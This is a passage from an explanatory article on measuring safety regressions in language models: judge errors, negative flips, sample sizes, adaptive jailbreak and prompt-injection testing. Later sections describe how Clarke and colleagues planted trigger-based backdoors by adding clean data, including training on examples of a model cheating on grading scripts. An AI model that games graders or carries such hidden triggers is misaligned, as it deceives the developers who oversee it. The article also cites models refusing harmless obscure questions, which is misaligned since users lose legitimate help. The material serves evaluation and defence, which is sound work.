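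The direction of the bias depends on the true rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that measured rates tend to be too high when the true rate is low and too low when it is high. It recommends correcting the estimate and reporting a confidence interval that allows for the judge's errors. The usual correction solves the equation above for the true rate:

$$\theta = \frac{\theta_{\text{measured}} - f}{r - f}$$

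This correction is hard to apply to rare failures because *f* has to be known very precisely. If the judge's false-alarm rate is 0.1% and people check it on 1,000 good answers, they will find no false alarms 37% of the time and two or more 26% of the time. The corrected rate in the example would be 0.21% if they found none and slightly below zero if they found two.

Judges that miss most failures cause the opposite problem, because they can make failures look rarer than they are. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a judge that caught only about a fifth of the failure patterns in customer-transaction agents. If that judge reported failures in 10% of cases, the true rate would be between 29% and 56%, depending on how many false alarms it raised. If it reported none, only an independent check by people could set a limit on the true rate. Angell and colleagues also warn that a capable misaligned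 model might cause harm that a judge fails to recognise.

Repeated sampling gives false alarms many chances to occur. If a judge wrongly flags one safe answer in 10,000, then a prompt that the model always answers safely has a 63% chance of being flagged at least once in 10,000 samples. Some of the 74.0% of prompts flagged for Llama-3.1-8B may therefore be false alarms. The same judge flagged only 17.9% of prompts for Olmo-3-7B, so if false alarms were equally common for both models, they could explain at most about 18 of Llama's 74 percentage points. They might be more common for Llama, though, if it words its refusals in a way that the judge tends to misclassify.

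*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that the judge's false alarms can change the ranking of attacks. Most tests count an attack as successful if the judge flags any of its answers. In one comparison, an attack that makes many attempts had the highest success rate by this count but the lowest after correction for false alarms. The paper recommends collecting several flagged answers for each request instead of stopping at the first.

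A false alarm can cause an even larger error in importance sampling. In the earlier example, the original model refuses almost every time and the second model refuses half the time, so each refusal has a weight of about 2. If the judge wrongly flags one refusal among the 500 draws, that mistake adds 2/500, or 0.4%, to an estimate that should be 0.01%. A developer can catch such errors by having a person read the flagged answers with the largest weights. Similarly, when Pinterest's measured rate jumps, its staff run the judge again on the same posts and send the flagged posts that affect the estimate most to experts before accepting that the rise is real.

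## Checking whether a training change made rare or adversarial cases worse

To find out whether a filter, cap or pruning step caused a model's failures, a developer has to train the model with and without that step, keep everything else the same, and compare the results on the cases where the step may have made behaviour worse. A failure rate for one finished model can't show what caused the failures.

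### Which models to train

Suppose a filter removes the 5,000 examples with the highest losses from a set of 100,000. This changes both the amount of data and its content, so a comparison between the filtered and unfiltered models mixes two effects. Two more models help to separate them:

| Training data | What a comparison with the filtered model shows |
|---|---|
| All 100,000 examples | The total effect of the filter |
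| 95,000 examples left after random removal | Whether it matters which examples the filter removes |
| The filtered data plus the rare valid examples that the filter removed | Whether losing those examples caused the damage |

The random control is necessary because some harmless examples weaken a model's refusals much more than others, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*. Gradient-based scores tend to rank short answers highest. If the filter uses one, the developer could add a second control that removes random examples of the same lengths, to check that the filter does more than delete short answers.

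A cap or a noise-robust loss doesn't remove any examples, so it needs a different control from methods that do. One option is to compute the usual weights for each batch and then shuffle them among the examples.

All the models should take the same number of training steps. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 everyday instructions, its safety score fell slowly from about 5 to 4, then quickly to below 1. A model that trains on less data stops earlier, so it could look much safer just because it stopped before the sudden drop.

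Each version also needs several training runs with different random seeds. Suppose the failure rate on a rare category varies between runs of the same recipe with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of 2.8 points, so a gap of 3 points could easily be due to chance. With five runs of each version, the standard deviation of the difference between their averages falls to 1.3 points, and the same gap is fairly strong evidence of a real difference. Adding test prompts does not reduce this variation between runs.

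The test should use the same prompts, judge and sampling settings for every model, and run without filters outside the model. On *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), a safety benchmark, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 got perfect scores because outside filters blocked every attack before it reached the models. A training change could have stopped either model from refusing harmful requests without affecting its score.

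### Counting the cases that got worse

A negative flip is a case that the old model handled correctly and the new one gets wrong. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defined the negative flip rate for image classifiers as the share of all test items that are negative flips, and *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) applied the idea to language tasks. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) studied negative flips caused by new training data, and *FlipGuard* (2024) studied those caused by preference training.

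Counting flips reveals changes that averages and quantiles can both miss. If the old model always fails on ten prompts and the new one always fails on ten others instead, the average and every quantile stay the same, but there are ten negative flips.

*V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for coding agents, counts flips both from unsafe to safe and from safe to unsafe. It ran Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8 four times on each of 719 combinations of a task and the software that operates the agent. The newer model was never compromised on 227 combinations where the older one had been, but it was compromised on seven where the older one had not. These seven are 1.0% of all combinations and 2.2% of the 316 that Opus 4.6 had handled safely. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, use the second denominator, so published flip rates are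 not always comparable. The seven cases are more useful to a developer than either percentage, because someone can read them and look for a common cause.

An update can improve the average and still cause many negative flips. *MUSCLE* (2024) found negative flip rates of more than 60% in some language model updates, with more flips when the average gain was smaller. Negative flips are also hard to predict. Sheng and Lu tested whether the old model's confidence could identify them in five ordinary updates. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, the old model was less confident on a flipped question than on an unflipped one 74% to 84% of the time. On a programming test, this was true only 44% to 64% of the time, where 50% is chance. Retesting only the prompts on which the old model had low confidence would therefore miss many regressions.

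Random sampling also produces flips. If a model has a 10% chance of failing on each prompt, and a tester compares two of its answers to each prompt, 9% of prompts will look like negative flips and another 9% like improvements. The number of flips between two runs of the same training recipe is therefore a better baseline than zero.

*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) reduced this noise by asking each model 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions ten times each. Average accuracy rose by 1.6 points from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, but the newer model was reliably better on 11.0% of the questions and reliably worse on 10.3%. It did worse in physics and better in law, economics and psychology. Comparing one most-probable answer from each model missed 179 of the 425 questions on which performance had changed in the repeated test, and 83 of the 329 changes it flagged were within the noise.

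The repeated test also gives false alarms, because it uses the same threshold for every question. The published threshold for the two Llama models is 0.167, so a shift of two answers in ten counts as reliable. If an unchanged model gets a question right half the time, its scores on two sets of ten answers will differ by at least two about 50% of the time. However, about 71% of the reported changes were shifts of at least four answers in ten, which chance would produce at most 12% of the time on any question where the model had not changed.

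To estimate the noise directly, a developer can pool both models' answers to each prompt, split them at random into two equal sets, and count how many prompts seem to have changed. (Cacioli instead swapped the two models' labels. This turns a gain into an equal loss, so it mostly tests whether gains outnumber losses.)

Choosing prompts because the old model did well on them creates another bias. Some of its perfect scores were due to luck, and those prompts will tend to look worse on any retest, even of the same model. The developer should use one set of the old model's answers to choose the prompts, then measure the change using new answers from both models.

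Sampling noise also inflates the upper quantiles of measured failure rates. If every prompt has a true failure rate of 5% and a tester samples ten answers to each, the 99th percentile of the measured rates will be about 30%. Both models need the same number of samples per prompt, or the one with fewer will seem to have a worse tail. The quantiles are still worth comparing, because the safety-trained Qwen-3.5-4B improved on average while its upper percentiles of estimated harm rose.

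### Using the removed examples as a test

To learn where to look for damage, reviewers should sort the examples the filter removed into corrupted ones, rare valid ones and ones they can't decide about. They need to know the relevant language or field, and they should not see the filter's scores, which could influence them. If they read a random 400 of the 5,000 removed examples and find 60 that are rare and valid, the full set probably contains between 575 and 925 such examples. To find them all, the reviewers would have to read the rest.

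Before training any model, the developer can set aside a random half of the removed examples. The unfiltered model trains on the other half, the filtered model trains on neither, and the developer tests both on the rare valid examples in the half that was set aside. Without this split, the unfiltered model would be tested on examples it had trained on, and it may have memorised the answers. Near-duplicates have to stay in the same half. If an example is the only one of its kind, someone has to write new prompts like it.

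Feldman and Zhang's removal experiment used a targeted test like this to show which images the model classified less accurately. A similar result for refusals would be much more informative than a small change in the overall refusal rate.

New prompts of the same kinds as the corrupted examples can also show whether the unfiltered model learned their errors, which the filter was meant to prevent. Without these prompts, the test would measure only what the filter made worse.

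A test for each rare kind of harmful request also needs harmless requests in the same language or field. Badhe and colleagues cite evidence that heavy instruction tuning can make models refuse obscure but harmless questions. A model that refuses everything in Amharic will get a perfect score on a test that contains only harmful Amharic requests.

### How many prompts the comparison needs

A test with no failures still allows for a failure rate above zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

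$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With 300 prompts and no failures, the upper bound is about 1%. With 3,000 it is 0.1%.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean result should change someone's mind. If a model's failure rate is either 1% or 0.5%, a clean result on 520 prompts multiplies the odds of the lower rate by about 14. If the rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result multiplies those odds by only 1.3. A clean benchmark can therefore be good evidence about common failures but almost no evidence about rare ones.

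Comparing two models takes more prompts than checking one. To detect a difference between failure rates *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, each model needs about

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

independent prompts. For 1% and 2%, this is 7.84 × 0.0295/0.0001, or about 2,300.

If the change affects only a slice that makes up 1% of inputs, a random sample needs about 230,000 prompts to include 2,300 from that slice. Detecting the change from the overall average alone would take about 16 million prompts per model, because a rise from 1% to 2% within the slice moves the average only from 1% to 1.01%. The developer therefore has to collect prompts from the slice on purpose.

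Giving both models the same prompts can reduce the number needed, because only prompts on which the models differ provide evidence of a change. If the new model fails on everything the old one failed on, plus another 1% of prompts, about 800 shared prompts are enough. If the two models' failures are unrelated, the number stays at about 2,300.

These figures assume independent prompts, but rewordings of one request are not independent. Suppose a developer makes 2,300 prompts by rewording each of 92 requests in 25 ways, and the correlation between the results for two rewordings of the same request is 0.5. The test is then about as informative as one with 177 independent prompts.

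A test with 40 scenarios can still detect a large change, but it would miss a rise from 1% to 2%. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compared old and new models from nine product families on the same 40 scenarios. The share of runs with violations fell in five families and rose in four. The largest increases were 22.8 percentage points for Grok and 14.9 for GPT, and both 95% confidence intervals excluded zero.

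### False alarms from checking many slices

Fifteen categories of harm in 20 languages make 300 slices, so a developer who collects 2,300 prompts for each slice would need 690,000 in total. Even these slices leave out differences within a language. For example, Badhe and colleagues' review describes models that do worse on Indian languages written in Roman letters than in their own scripts.

If nothing has changed, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate will flag about 15 of the 300 slices. Dividing the 5% by 300 keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%, but each slice then needs about 6,300 prompts. The developer can use fewer prompts by treating the first round as a search and retesting the flagged slices on new prompts. On average, fewer than one of the 15 false alarms would be flagged again. The developer can also choose a few slices in advance, based on what the filter removed, and reserve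 the strictest test for those.

Slices with no failures need a similar correction. If a single slice has no failures in 300 prompts, the upper bound on its failure rate is 1%. If all 300 slices have no failures, a bound that holds for every slice at once is about 2.9%. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) notes the same problem in reliability engineering and safety certification, where people monitor many possible failures that have never occurred.

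### Preference training that improved one average

*More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2025) shows why a single safety score is not enough. Li and colleagues trained four models with up to 7 billion parameters on about 100,000 examples from Anthropic's helpful and harmless conversations. They tested each model before this training, after supervised fine-tuning, and after either PPO or DPO.

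| Test | Average change after preference training |
|---|---|
| Recognising immoral acts | 31% better |
| Avoiding toxic text | Little change |
| Agreeing with stereotypes | 150% more often |
| Answering truthfully | 25% less accurate |
| Protecting private information | 12% more leakage |

These are relative changes. The models at first failed to recognise 56.8% of the immoral acts, and that share fell to 38.3% with PPO and 40.3% with DPO.

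Even the improvement on the ethics test is open to question. All 983 acts in that test were immoral, so the correct answer was always that the act was against human morality. The stereotype test counted every "yes" as a sign of bias. A model that had only learned to say "yes" more often would therefore improve on the ethics test and get worse on the stereotype test. Li and colleagues suggest that preference training taught the models to agree with users, but they use this to explain only the rise in bias. Adding morally acceptable acts to the ethics test would show whether it also explains the improvement.

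Testing after each stage showed that supervised fine-tuning caused most of the rise in bias and most of the loss of truthfulness. The study did not test a filter, and its results are averages over whole benchmarks, so it gives no direct evidence about rare cases. But a developer who had measured only the ethics score would have missed three large declines in average results, and a decline confined to rare cases would be much easier to miss.

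### Comparing models under attack

Replaying attacks found against the old model tends to make the new one look better. Attackers kept those attacks because they worked on the old model, so a new model with just as many weaknesses in different places would resist many of them. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, a report on the model's safety tests, OpenAI says it expected earlier models to refuse fewer of its fixed adversarial prompts because attackers had designed the prompts to beat those models. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that had supplied no training data. This helps to show whether Astra's robustness extends beyond the attacks it trained on, but it doesn't make the comparison with older models fair.

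Replaying old attacks is a good way to check that known weaknesses remain fixed. For a fair comparison, the developer also has to search for new attacks against each model, with the same attacker, number of attempts, feedback and judge. Trying the attacks that worked on each model against the other then shows which weaknesses the two models share.

Recent evidence suggests that fixed tests can be very misleading. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) cites defences that reportedly stopped almost all attacks in fixed tests but failed more than 90% of the time against attackers who adapted to them. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), an automated search succeeded in 69% of a selected set of cases, while human attackers collectively succeeded in all of them. An automated search that finds no successful attacks is therefore also weak evidence of safety.

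*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page to take control of an agent. On a small Qwen model, defences with low failure rates in fixed tests failed up to 50% of the time against adaptive attacks. However, the fixed tests used 420 cases, while the adaptive tests used 40 that were known to be vulnerable, so part of the gap comes from the choice of cases.

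The amount of effort can also affect whether a regression is visible. Suppose each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success against the old model and a 3% chance against the new one.

| Attempts | Attacker succeeds against the old model | Attacker succeeds against the new model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 3% |
| 10 | 10% | 26% |
| 100 | 63% | 95% |
| 500 | 99% | Almost 100% |

A test that allowed 500 attempts would show almost no difference between the models, although the new one is three times as easy to attack. Kaur similarly points out that an attack that works equally well on safe and unsafe models gives the tester no information about which kind they have. Results should therefore cover a range of levels of attack effort.

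*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested three Anthropic models with two kinds of automated attack, using the same 7,826 harmful requests. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models rated the answer harmful. The success rate was 5.76% for Opus 4.8, 2.72% for Fable 5 and 8.19% for the newer Fable 5.1. Opus 4.8 did worst on child safety and cybersecurity, while Fable 5.1 did worst on categories such as economic crime.

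The apparent regression from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 is hard to interpret because Franco tested Fable 5.1 with a newer attacker model. If the newer attacker is stronger, that could explain part of the difference. Running it on Fable 5 as well would help show how much.

Franco ran fixed attacks only on the two older models, where they succeeded at most 0.17% of the time. The best adaptive attack succeeded 8.5% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 5.0% of the time against Fable 5. A developer who had used only the fixed attacks would have concluded that both models were almost immune.

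### Behaviour that appears only with a trigger

Some regressions appear only when a prompt contains a particular feature, or trigger. Clarke and colleagues created hidden backdoors of this kind by adding clean data. In one experiment, they instructed a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for prompts that contained the name Michael. The lists contained no German words. A copy of the original model trained only on these lists never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for prompts without the name, the new model responded in German to 72% of test prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

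They explain this with a simple regression model. In the first dataset, the task (continuing a list) and the trigger (the name) always appear together, so training can't tell which one goes with the unusual behaviour. The clean lists show that the task alone does not. With *n<sub>p</sub>* poisoned examples and *n<sub>c</sub>* clean ones, the share of the behaviour that the model picks up is

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a+q\,n_c)}$$

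where *q* is 1 if the clean examples match the poisoned task exactly and 0 if they are unrelated. The constants *a* and *c* set how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With the values that Clarke and colleagues chose for illustration, *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, *L* is 3% for the 5,000 poisoned examples alone and 76% with the clean ones added.

The formula also suggests that a good filter may not remove the behaviour. If the filter caught 90% of the poisoned examples and kept all the clean ones, *L* would still be 25%. In the experiments, about 500 poisoned examples among 100,000 clean ones were enough for the model to start learning the trigger.

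In their misalignment experiment, the poisoned examples showed a model cheating on small tasks, under a system prompt that told it to care only about passing the grading script. The clean examples were the untrained model's own answers under an ordinary prompt. This table shows how often the trained models gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions:

| Model | With the training prompt | With a similar but new prompt | With an ordinary prompt |
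|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 4.3% | 5.0% | About the same |
| 20% poisoned, 80% clean | 15.7% | 9.5% | 4.5% |

A test with ordinary prompts would have missed the problem. The similar prompt revealed part of it, so testers don't need to know the exact trigger. They can list features that recur in the training data, such as system prompts, names and source labels, and ask the model the same questions with and without each one. Each feature adds another slice to test, so the corrections for false alarms apply here too.

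The 15.7% figure is the average of three runs, each measured at its peak misalignment, so it somewhat overstates the typical rate. The language-model experiments also used only small models and data built for the purpose.

Clarke and colleagues put a white patch on 500 digits in a classifier's training data and labelled them all as 7. The trained classifier then mistook 9.8% of other patched digits for a 7. Adding 9,000 clean digits of the poisoned classes raised this rate to 60.5%. As a control, they instead added 9,000 clean digits of other classes, which lowered the rate to 6.2%. The increase therefore came from the content of the added data, not its amount.

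### What developers report in system cards

Besides averages, the GPT-6 Astra card gives results by category, 95% confidence intervals for fixed jailbreak tests, and success against adaptive attackers for different numbers of attempts. OpenAI ran its tests of harmful requests and jailbreaks without the outside safeguards, which makes it easier to see changes in the model itself. A later update to the card cautions that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

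The card also reports a decline in one category, the handling of hateful images, and describes it as not statistically significant. The model may still have got worse in this category. A test with 300 prompts per model would detect a doubling of the failure rate from 1% to 2% less than a fifth of the time. A confidence interval for the difference would show how large a decline the test could have missed.

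Testers also have to separate regressions from deliberate policy changes. Anthropic reports in its card for Claude Fable 5.1 that the model's safeguards block the same risky exchanges as Fable 5's, except that they now allow some searching for vulnerabilities in source code. A tester who scored both models by the old rules would count these permitted answers as negative flips. Ideally, testers would score both models' answers under each set of rules.

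*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined how developers report results at or near zero. The OpenAI result covered repeated attempts at one task. Anthropic counted a task as solved if any of 30 attempts succeeded, and Google's Gemini report used the same kind of rule with 5 to 30 attempts, depending on the challenge's difficulty. The paper's audit used the earliest suitable document from each developer, so it doesn't show how common each practice is.

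These differences matter when someone applies the 3/*n* rule. Suppose a developer reports that a model failed all 30 attempts at each of ten tasks. Treating these as 300 independent trials gives an upper bound of 1%. But if the tasks are a random sample and the developer wants to know what share of similar tasks the model could solve within 30 attempts, there are only ten trials, and the upper bound is 26%. If all 300 attempts had been at a single task, the 1% bound would apply only to that task.
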